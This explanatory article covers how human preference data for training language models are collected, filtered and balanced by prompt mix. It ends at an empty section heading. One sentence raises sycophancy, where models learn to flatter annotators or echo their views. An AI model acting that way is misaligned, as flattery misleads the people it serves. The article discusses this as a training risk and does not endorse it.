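# Controlling the quality and prompt mix of human preference data for training AI models

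## How human preference data are collected and used in training

Human preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Each record holds a prompt (a question or request), the answers, and a *label*, which is one person's judgment on one pair of answers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This happens late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and has usually also learned from example answers that people wrote.

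Developers collect human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But developers learn what people want only through single choices on particular prompts, so they need to control which prompts go into the dataset and how well people judge the answers. Some developers pay specialist companies for the judgments and others gather them from crowds, which affects both the mix of prompts and the quality of the judgments.

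### From one comparison to a reward model

Suppose someone asks a model how many moons Mars has, and the model produces two answers: A, "Mars has one moon, Phobos", and B, "Mars has no moons". An annotator reads both and picks A.

One such choice is of little use alone, but a developer with many thousands of them can train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts human preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single score. To get from scores to choices, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to the same prompt, then

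P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator clicks B by mistake, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The push on the gap equals one minus the probability given to the recorded choice, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the mistaken one. Because the reward model already ranks this pair correctly,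 the wrong label moves it nearly three times as far as the right one.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both has no effect. Rafailov and colleagues show that any shift that depends only on the prompt leaves both the predicted preferences and the best possible trained model unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 1.5 does not mean that an answer is good.

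Annotators often see more than two answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had people rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. This saves a lot of time, but the pairs are not independent, since they all come from one person judging one prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data and predicted new judgments worse) after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved this. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore be much larger than the number of independent judgments behind it.

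### From labels to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, called the *policy*, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. As a formula, training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the starting model)

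where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain why developers need it: the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those that people judged, and a policy that drifts far enough away can collect high scores for answers nobody would like.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labels themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For the Mars pair the loss is

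loss = −log σ( β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability under the starting model, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but an answer's score now measures how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the RLHF methods they compared it with, though they tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

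Label quality still matters when a developer switches to DPO. DPO uses the same data, as Lambert stresses, and its updates give the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label. A mislabelled pair gets the same extra weight as in the numerical example.

Unlike DPO in its basic form, RLHF needs a second set of prompts to train the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 training prompts with human rankings for the reward model and another 31,000 unlabelled prompts, all from customers, for the reinforcement learning. Basic DPO has no reinforcement learning stage, so its prompt mix consists only of the prompts in the labelled dataset.

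Some recent reward models write out an assessment before they score. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such generative reward models generalized better than Bradley-Terry ones. Human labels are still the standard in training these models, which are rewarded according to how closely their predicted scores and ranking match the human ones.

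### Why a label is relative

Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos, so the answer that the annotator chose is wrong. The label is still correct, because A is closer to the truth than B. Lambert writes that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong. But the pair provides no direct evidence about the answer "two moons", because the annotator never saw it. The choice of answers to compare therefore limits what a model can learn from the labels, which is one reason developers want *on-policy data*, with answers from the model in training or a closely related one.

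What a label means also depends on what the annotator was asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets that Anthropic collected in parallel. For both, crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply, while those on the other task tried to provoke harmful output and picked the *more harmful* reply. A developer who pooled the two datasets without reversing the labels from the second task would train a model towards harm.

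Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so workers could differ even within a task. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of the other quality, while models trained on a mixture could predict both. The helpfulness and harmlessness data differed in both the prompts and the question workers were asked, so the result does not show which difference mattered more.

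### Rankings, ratings and thumbs

Most developers train on rankings, which are judgments of one answer against another. The annotator may have two buttons or a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and the eight-point scale of Bai and colleagues, which had no midpoint and so forced a choice. For reward model training, Bai and colleagues, like many others, kept only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected", so a pair the annotator could barely separate counts as much as an obvious one.

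A rating scores a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Ratings can show that two answers were both poor, which a forced choice between them hides, but they only work if annotators agree on what a 4 looks like. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons instead of ratings on its public voting site because it is hard to hold a large and varied crowd to one grading standard. Developers can also turn ratings into pairs. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, the highest-rated answer to each prompt was matched with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Ratings are useful as supporting information too. The InstructGPT labelers gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and flagged specific faults, such as invented facts.

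Products tend to collect less detailed feedback, usually a thumbs up or down on one answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions in a chat product and lists other possible signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. It favours hearts because, although few users leave them, a large product collects enough of them, their meaning is clear, and they correlate with longer-term satisfaction. A heart is not a comparison, because the user has seen only one answer. Some training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can use feedback on single answers directly.

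### Where the judgments come from

*Vendor-curated data* come from a company that recruits, instructs, pays and checks annotators to a client's specification. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models. *Crowd-sourced data* come from people whose judgments no vendor manages. These people may be crowd workers doing small paid tasks, volunteers on an open project, visitors to a public voting site (where labels are called votes), or users of a product.

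The table gives the usual arrangement for each source. "Buyer" here means the developer that wants the data, even where no money changes hands.

| Source | Who writes the prompts | Who chooses the answers shown | Who judges | What motivates the judges | What the buyer can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-managed annotators | The buyer, the annotators or the buyer's customers | The buyer, by supplying the models | Annotators whom the vendor recruits and checks | Pay and further work | Instructions, prompt mix, choice of annotators; delivered batches can go back for correction |
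| Paid crowd workers | Often the workers | The buyer | The workers | Pay | Task wording, models, who may continue; little oversight of each judgment |
| Volunteers | Often the volunteers | The project | The volunteers | Interest in the project | Guidelines and published records; no power to order more of a topic |
| Public voting site | Visitors | The site's operator | The same visitors | Free use of many models | Released votes, which the buyer can filter or reweight afterwards |
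| Product users | Users, in the course of their own tasks | The company behind the product | The same users | A better answer to their own question | Interface, models and usage logs; not the reasons behind a click |

Real projects don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, some through the data vendor Scale AI and some through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It then did much of a vendor's work itself, including screening the applicants, writing the instructions and answering questions in a shared chat room. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has turned public voting into a business. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of the course that accompanies the textbook, it reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

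The sources also differ in how many people contributed. In a comparison by Chiang and colleagues, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or roughly 2,400 each. OpenAssistant, an open project, had 13,500 volunteers who contributed about five conversations each. Chatbot Arena had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user. Thousands of judgments from one person can teach a developer a good deal about that person's habits, while two votes reveal almost nothing. However, when a dataset comes from only 143 people, their quirks can affect all of it.

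### Prompts and labels from different sources

The table has separate columns for prompts and judges because a developer can get them from different places. For InstructGPT, for example, most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, while hired contractors ranked the answers. The *prompt distribution* (the mix of topics, languages, difficulty and length) therefore reflected what customers asked for, while OpenAI still chose who judged the answers. On Chatbot Arena, the same visitor supplies both the prompt and the vote, but a developer could keep the visitors' prompts, discard their votes, and pay annotators to judge new answers.

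Good labels do not make up for prompts that differ from those the model will serve. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. They compared the resulting models with a version trained on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts, mostly like those customers sent. On customer prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model's answer only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's only 26.8%. The paper offers the prompt mix as one explanation. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically and so fill the public collections, made up about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The example answers also differed, so the prompt mix probably does not account for the whole gap. The comparison still shows why developers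 need a *target distribution*, the mix of prompts the finished model is meant to serve, to compare their data with.

A labeler who did not write the prompt has to guess what its author wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong, and they told labelers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. One reason to have different people write prompts and judge answers is that people might reward sycophancy when judging answers to their own prompts, favoring answers that flatter them or echo their views. Lambert, who credits the question to the researcher John Schulman, lists it as an open problem. He notes that separating the two jobs is difficult in a long conversation, because the person typing has to choose a reply before the exchange can continue.

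Developers also mix whole datasets. NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, its own human-annotated dataset, along with some synthetic safety data and part of a release of 140,000 Arena votes. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) again combines HelpSteer3 with Arena votes and adds "some more recently collected human preference data".

### What developers publish

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model (one that anyone can download) has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. In his lecture, he says more cautiously that "very few" have. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. Such releases are unusual, partly because vendors' default contract terms often forbid clients to publish the data they buy.

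Outsiders may have the released labels without knowing exactly how the annotators worked, or a description of the collection method without the labels it produced. They can seldom trace a model's behaviour back through the data to the instructions annotators received, a gap Lambert describes as largely unaudited.

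## Choosing prompts and responses for a commissioned dataset

A developer that commissions preference data can choose the prompt topics before anyone judges a response. It sets a target distribution, finds a source of prompts, sorts them into groups, decides how many to take from each, and chooses the models that will respond. NVIDIA has published these choices for each dataset in its HelpSteer series, so the series illustrates them in practice.

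### Writing down the target

A developer can set a target prompt mix by counting what users already ask for. OpenAI had contractors sort the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward model data by type of use. Writing and brainstorming made up a large share, open question answering 12.4%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%, while summarization, classification and extraction each made up less than 5%. A developer hoping to serve similar customers could commission prompts in these proportions.

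A developer may want more of a task than users request, often because its model is bad at it. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report that models they had trained on data from OpenAssistant, the volunteer project, were weak at rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction and closed question answering (answering from a supplied text). The NVIDIA team thought volunteers might be put off by the long reference texts these tasks usually require, so it commissioned prompts for them. After NVIDIA discarded about 20% of the initial set, 10,459 prompts remained. The vendor Scale AI had written about half of these, and the rest came from templates. The prompts averaged 2,492 characters, against 398 in OpenAssistant.

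The HelpSteer paper's account of its quotas is hard to follow. It gives about 10% to each category and "the remaining 20%" to the five weak tasks. With eight categories, the figures add up only if each got 10% and the five weak tasks shared the extra 20%, which would put those five at about 14% each and 70% together. The same five tasks made up about 19% of InstructGPT's customer prompts. HelpSteer alone would be an odd training mix for a general chatbot, but NVIDIA combined it with OpenAssistant, and quotas like these only make sense for the combined data.

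### Groups and quotas

A developer choosing prompts from a pool, such as 900 from 10,000 user prompts, can draw them at random or use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the pool into groups and drawing from each one separately.

| Group | Prompts in the pool | In proportion to the pool | Equal numbers | Target of 40/20/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 7,000 | 630 | 300 | 360 |
| Travel | 2,500 | 225 | 300 | 180 |
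| Tax | 500 | 45 | 300 | 360 |

Proportional sampling reproduces the pool's mix. Taking equal numbers from each group gives the reward model a fair amount to learn from in every group, though users asked about homework 14 times as often as tax. The last column follows a target the developer chose, and it uses most of the tax prompts. An order of 1,500 on the same target would need 600 tax prompts, more than the pool holds, so the developer would have to pay someone to write the rest.

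Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of the prompts for *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's second dataset, from ShareGPT, a platform where ChatGPT users voluntarily share their conversations. They used BERTopic, a program that clusters similar texts, to sort the prompts into about 1,000 topics, and sampled evenly from each. An NVIDIA language model then scored every prompt from 1 to 5 for complexity, based on how many instructions and constraints it contained. The team also sampled evenly across the complexity levels, except that they gave the top level double weight because models in real use have to handle prompts with several requirements. If every level had enough prompts, the top level would make up a third of the dataset and each other level a sixth.

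The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts spread over many topics, with only about ten per topic. It no longer reflects what ShareGPT users asked about most. The two sampling rules also conflict slightly, because doubling the weight of hard prompts makes the spread across topics less even if hard prompts are more common in some topics than in others. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 did much better than ones trained on older open datasets, but the answers and labels also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling.

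### Prompts that annotators can judge

The prompt mix also depends on who will judge the responses. The HelpSteer2 annotators all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and NVIDIA did not expect them to know other languages or how to program. It therefore removed prompts that were not in English or contained code, and told annotators to skip any that remained. People often use chatbots for programming, so this left a large gap. Reweighting the data later could not fill it because the dataset had no coding examples.

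For its next dataset, NVIDIA matched annotators' expertise to the prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, of which 46.0% are general, 12.2% cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 21.9% are code and 19.9% are multilingual. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM tasks, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the multilingual tasks. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, STEM and code tasks, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual tasks.

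NVIDIA went back to ShareGPT for code and multilingual prompts because it had not used those in HelpSteer2. It took general and STEM prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, to avoid picking the same prompts again. WildChat is also more recent, with conversations up to April 2024, while ShareGPT ends in April 2023.

Within these groups, NVIDIA sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity and the ShareGPT prompts by language. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3*, a companion paper on the same prompts, that the language quotas mostly followed what ShareGPT had available. As a result, Python accounts for 38.2% of the code prompts and Chinese for 30.2% of the multilingual ones. The multilingual prompts cover thirteen languages besides English, but not Hindi or Arabic. A developer building a product for India would need different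 quotas and probably a different source of prompts.

The 12.2% STEM share may reflect how many STEM prompts happened to be in the mix, rather than a quota. NVIDIA considered STEM too broad a term, so it did not separate STEM from general prompts before sending them to Scale AI, which sorted them by hand and passed the STEM prompts to its specialists.

Automatic sorting also makes mistakes. The model that identified programming languages sometimes named a framework such as Flask instead of Python, and it put some prompts in the wrong natural language, which annotators then had to skip. NVIDIA also deliberately dropped prompts of under ten characters, most of them greetings, and questions about the chatbot's identity from the general and STEM pool. It removed potentially unsafe prompts from all groups. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave a reward model with little evidence of how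 a chatbot should introduce itself or refuse a dangerous request. NVIDIA filled part of this gap for Nemotron 3 Nano by adding synthetic safety data.

### Invented prompts and prompts from real use

All the ShareGPT and WildChat prompts came from people who wanted something from a chatbot. For Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, annotators instead made up a prompt, read two answers and picked one (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *LLAMA 2*, 2023). Meta's researchers chose pairs over other formats mainly because pairs let them collect a wider variety of prompts.

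Commissioning a dataset gives the buyer a lot of control over its prompts. Meta could ask for prompts on a skill its model lacked, and annotators working on safety had instructions to write adversarial ones. But a commissioned dataset leaves out requests that a paid annotator would not think to write, such as those from someone working on a forty-page document with a deadline. The average prompt in Llama 2's data was about 31 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so very few can have contained a pasted contract or report.

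InstructGPT's customer prompts came from real needs. OpenAI took at most 200 from any one user, so that a few heavy users could not dominate, and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. It also split the training and test data by customer, so the test measured performance for customers whose prompts the model had not learned from. But none of the prompts came from the products that customers had built on OpenAI's models, and more than 96% of the data was in English.

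Developers cannot collect prompts from real users of a product that does not exist yet. The original GPT-3 was not built to follow instructions, so customers seldom typed plain instructions to it, and OpenAI's labelers had to write the first batch themselves. They based some of these on use cases that people had described when applying for access. This seems a sensible compromise, because the invented prompts still reflected real needs.

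Logs of real use also reflect how good the model was when people typed the prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts in ShareGPT are relatively easy, because ChatGPT was weaker in languages other than English in early 2023 and users may have kept their requests simple. Users who had given up on a task would not appear in the logs. Old prompts can stay in use for years. NVIDIA was still training Nemotron 3 Super on HelpSteer3 in 2026, about three years after the last ShareGPT conversation.

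Neither source alone is enough for most products. HelpSteer2 took most of its prompts from ShareGPT, but NVIDIA added a small number of its own for summarization, extraction and closed question answering, which businesses need and ShareGPT users rarely asked for.

### Which models answer

A buyer also has to decide whose answers the annotators will compare. For the first HelpSteer, a single NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. HelpSteer2 used only two answers per prompt, to make the annotators' job easier, and always took them from different sources. Three generations of NVIDIA models wrote about 86% of the answers, the open model Mixtral wrote 7.9%, and people working for Scale AI wrote the remaining 5.9%. HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models, most of them from other companies, ranging from 2 billion to several hundred billion parameters.

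The quality of the answers affects what a reward model can learn from their labels. Between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, the correlation between annotators' coherence and helpfulness ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues explain that nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy. This explanation is plausible, although the prompts had also changed. A reward model trained on the older answers would have learned partly to detect incoherence, which is rare in newer models' answers.

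Licences narrow the choice of models. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and NVIDIA wanted to release data that companies could use commercially, so it kept only the users' messages and discarded ChatGPT's replies. In longer conversations, this left users responding to answers that were no longer there. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA trained a model to write replacement replies that fit what the user said next. In one example, a user asks how to calm a friend who is about to resign, and then asks for a joke about resigning. The replacement reply suggests trying humor, so the request for a joke makes sense. Some conversations still contained contradictions, which the team accepted because annotators could still judge the final answer. About 29% of the HelpSteer2 prompts are these longer conversations, so even "real" prompts may be partly reconstructed.

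NVIDIA generated most of the HelpSteer2 answers with its own models, so they were fairly close to what its next model would produce. Other developers who download the dataset get answers from someone else's models, so no public release can be on-policy for everyone who uses it.

### Collecting in rounds as the model improves

A developer that wants on-policy data has to keep buying it, because its model changes with every round of training. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the Llama 2 chat model improved, it wrote different kinds of answers, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it trained on. Meta therefore had its latest models answer new prompts before each round of tuning. The two answers to a prompt came from different variants of the model, with different settings for randomness, so that annotators would have more varied answers to compare.

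Meta bought about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta brought in more annotators and they worked faster with practice. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, which Touvron and colleagues call a curriculum. A reward model gave progressively lower scores to answers on the later prompts, a sign that these prompts were harder. The average prompt grew only from 25 tokens to 32, while the average answer grew from 159 to 259.

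The on-policy rule has exceptions. Meta started its reward models on open datasets, whose answers came from other sources, and kept those data in the mix after its own arrived because it saw no harm from them. It also hoped the variety would make the reward model harder to fool. Fresh data seem to be needed to keep a reward model accurate on the current policy, but older data may still be useful.

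For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta collected new preference data in each of six rounds. It again made the prompts more complex as the model improved, this time targeting areas where the model lagged. Meta trained the reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, which is reasonable because DPO trains the policy directly on the answers in each pair. General English made up 82.0% of the comparisons, coding 6.9%, reasoning and tool use 5.9%, and other languages 5.2%. This mix is much narrower than that of HelpSteer3-Preference, although 5% of a very large dataset can still be a lot of data.

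Meta also used different models to generate responses for different subjects. It trained one version of Llama 3 mainly on code and another mainly on languages other than English, and used them to collect better annotations in those areas. Without these versions, annotators working in a language such as Thai would have had to choose between two poor answers.

### Near-ties

Llama 2's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply and the share in the highest fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the models improved, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Meta was also adding annotators and making the prompts harder over the same weeks, so the cause is not completely certain, but harder prompts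 should normally expose more differences between answers.

Preference data becomes less informative as a model improves, because more of the comparisons are close calls. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of test pairs where their preference was strongest but only 54.7% where it was weakest, and guessing would give 50%. The batches also grew over time, so nearly half of all the comparisons came from the last three weeks, when close calls were most common.

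For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs from the top two of four grades. It also had annotators improve some of the preferred answers by editing them or telling the model what to fix. Each improved answer ranked above the original two, so Meta could get a useful comparison even when the original pair was close.

A buyer who sees many near-ties should check the prompts and the annotators before concluding that its models are similarly good. In HelpSteer3-Preference, most general, STEM and code judgments clearly favored one answer, while the multilingual ones clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: the older ShareGPT prompts may have been too easy to separate the models, or Translated's annotators may have been more inclined to hedge than Scale AI's. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their judgments did not cluster around a tie. This somewhat supports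 the second explanation but does not settle the matter, since even an old programming question may be hard.

Another option is to remove unhelpful pairs before paying anyone to judge them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, begin with the prompts. Both the model in training and GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, answer each prompt, and an existing reward model scores the answers. The prompt stays only if

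score of GPT-4's answer − score of the model's own answer > ε

where ε is a threshold set in advance. The idea is that a model has little left to learn from prompts it already handles about as well as GPT-4. Next, several models write answers to the remaining prompts and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 5. Pairs with equal ratings go, and so do very lopsided ones such as a 5 against a 1, which a reward model can presumably tell apart already. Only then do annotators see them. The first filter removes about 10% of the candidates and the second nearly 60% of what is left. The team discards almost half of the remainder after human review, so about 20% of the original candidates survive.

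Hu and colleagues found that about 30,000 pairs that had passed human review produced slightly better reward models than about 54,000 pairs taken from the stage just before it. That supports the human review, but they did not compare hard prompts with unselected ones. The filters also change the prompt mix in ways a buyer might not want. If GPT-4 and the model both fail badly at a prompt, the gap between their scores is small and the prompt is removed, even though it may be the kind of task that needs work. Factual questions with one short answer are also likely to be removed, because two correct answers will get the same rating. A buyer who sets quotas at the start should therefore count the prompts in each group again after filtering and order more for any group that is below its quota.

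## Measuring and correcting the prompt mix of crowd-sourced data

A developer that gathers preferences from a crowd can rarely set quotas for types of prompt in advance. People type what interests them, so the prompt mix depends on who uses the site, why they came and what the site lets them do. After collecting the data, the developer has to measure how far its mix is from the target distribution.

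### Who writes Arena's prompts

Visitors to Arena, known for a time as LMArena, choose their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They also warned that prompts typed into a chat page may differ from the requests models receive in companies' products.

The prompts still cover many topics. Chiang and colleagues found 600 topic clusters, the largest with only about 1% of the prompts. But a crowd with varied interests may not be representative. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, mentions a released sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

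AI news also changes which prompts people send. LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* covers 355,575 battles (comparisons between two models) from May to December 2024. About 2.1% of the prompts were some version of "hi". Visitors also like to send puzzles that models are known to get wrong, such as "how many r's are in strawberry", and these became more common when a new model came out. These puzzles were among the top prompts in the week of 8 August, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A developer who trained on that week's votes would have had too many letter-counting puzzles.

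The site's rules also affect the prompt mix. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words. Someone who wanted help with a long contract could not paste it in, and probably had little reason to come back.

### The July 2025 release

In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with votes, collected since 17 April. NVIDIA drew on this release for Nemotron 3 Nano. LMArena classed about a third of recent prompts as hard. Slightly more than half were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages. Of the conversations voted on up to January 2024, 77% were in English.

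LMArena also compared the categories over time and found that the shares of hard prompts and coding had grown, while those of mathematics, creative writing and instruction following had shrunk. The drop in instruction following was largely an artefact of a change in classifier. LMArena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, and it had switched from a Llama 3 model to DeepSeek V3. In a test against labels from four other large models, DeepSeek had higher precision than Llama for this category, so a larger share of the prompts it put there belonged there, but lower recall, so it missed more of the prompts that belonged. The category's share would therefore have fallen even if visitors had typed the same things. A developer comparing two periods, or comparing a crowd with its own users, should run the same classifier over both sets of prompts.

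The measured prompt mix also depends on whether the developer counts votes or sessions. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models answering each time. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes. LMArena counted each session once when it calculated these shares. Counting every vote would have given that one session more weight than a hundred sessions with a single vote each.

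### Drift and repetition

Crowds change, so a measurement of the prompt mix goes out of date. Singh and colleagues found that the non-English share of Arena's prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The Chinese share reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The timing suggests that the new leaderboard attracted Chinese speakers, many of whom did not stay.

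The figures after August 2024 come from a much smaller sample, because the audit's public records end that month and the later data depend on battles involving Cohere's own models. Still, LMArena also reported a non-English share of nearly half for mid-2025, so the overall trend looks sound.

The audit also measured repetition in 197,217 prompts from single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% counting near-identical ones.

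These rates may not hold for the whole site. Greetings and one-line puzzles are probably more common in single-turn conversations. Cohere was also testing several extra models in March, and a battle between two of its models would send it the same prompt twice. Unless the team removed such cases, they may have inflated the March figure. LMArena found that many duplicates come from one person submitting the same prompt repeatedly on the same day.

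Repetition can also inflate a model's test scores. If a developer trains on one month's prompts and tests on the next month's, the model will have seen some of the test prompts during training. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data greatly improved a model's results on a test built from Arena prompts. To avoid simple repeats, a developer should remove any test prompt that matches a training prompt.

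### A French crowd

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, with a very different crowd. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site opened in October 2024 and had collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French and 8.6% in English. French made up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier collection of conversations from the team behind Chatbot Arena.

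compar:IA would therefore be a much better source for a French chatbot, but it has its own slant. Science and technology made up 17.7% of the topic labels and education 14.3%, which Termignon and colleagues think may reflect heavy use in schools and universities. The school share could grow. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI lessons, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through it in 2026.

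Prompts from professional work are scarce. Visitors know the project may publish anything they type, so they are often reluctant to enter confidential material. Law accounted for 3.5% of the topic labels and health for 3.2%, and many of those prompts are presumably general questions rather than a lawyer's or doctor's work. The project also withholds any conversation in which its filter detects personal data, about 5% of the total. That is sensible, but it probably removes a disproportionate number of CVs, personal letters and medical questions.

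Termignon and colleagues also warn that people who come to any voting site to compare models may write short, simple prompts to test them, instead of bringing a task they need done. compar:IA's publicity may also encourage more questions about French language and culture than French speakers would normally ask a chatbot.

The site also collects far fewer votes than prompts, partly because one vote can cover a conversation with several prompts and partly because some visitors leave without voting. Those visitors may ask about different things than visitors who vote, so a developer who wants preference data should measure the prompt mix only in conversations with votes.

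### From category counts to MAUVE

The simplest way to measure a mismatch is to sort the crowd's prompts and a sample of target prompts into the same categories and compare the shares. Suppose a crowd's prompts are 20% code, 75% chat and 5% questions about documents, while the target is 20% code, 40% chat and 40% questions about documents. The chat share is 35 percentage points too high and the document share is 35 points too low, so 35 of every 100 prompts would have to change from chat to questions about documents.

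Category counts are easy to act on because they show what is missing. But they don't show differences within a category. Two datasets could both be 20% code, with one full of homework exercises and the other full of bugs in large commercial programs.

MAUVE can pick up some of these differences without predefined categories. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced it to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two collections of texts. A language model first turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then groups the embeddings into clusters and records what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Call these two sets of shares P and Q. The program blends them in varying proportions:

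R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

For each blend it calculates how far P and Q each diverge from R. Plotting the two divergences against each other as λ changes gives a curve, and the area under the curve, after rescaling, is the MAUVE score. Collections with identical cluster shares score 1, and those with almost no clusters in common score close to 0.

The score does not show which prompts are missing, so a developer still has to read examples from the clusters where P and Q differ most. The score also needs a baseline, because even two random samples from the same source will not match perfectly. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found an average score of 0.96 for random samples of English prompts from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that NVIDIA used for HelpSteer3. A developer can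 get a baseline for its own data by splitting one collection at random and comparing the halves.

### Does a mismatch hurt the model?

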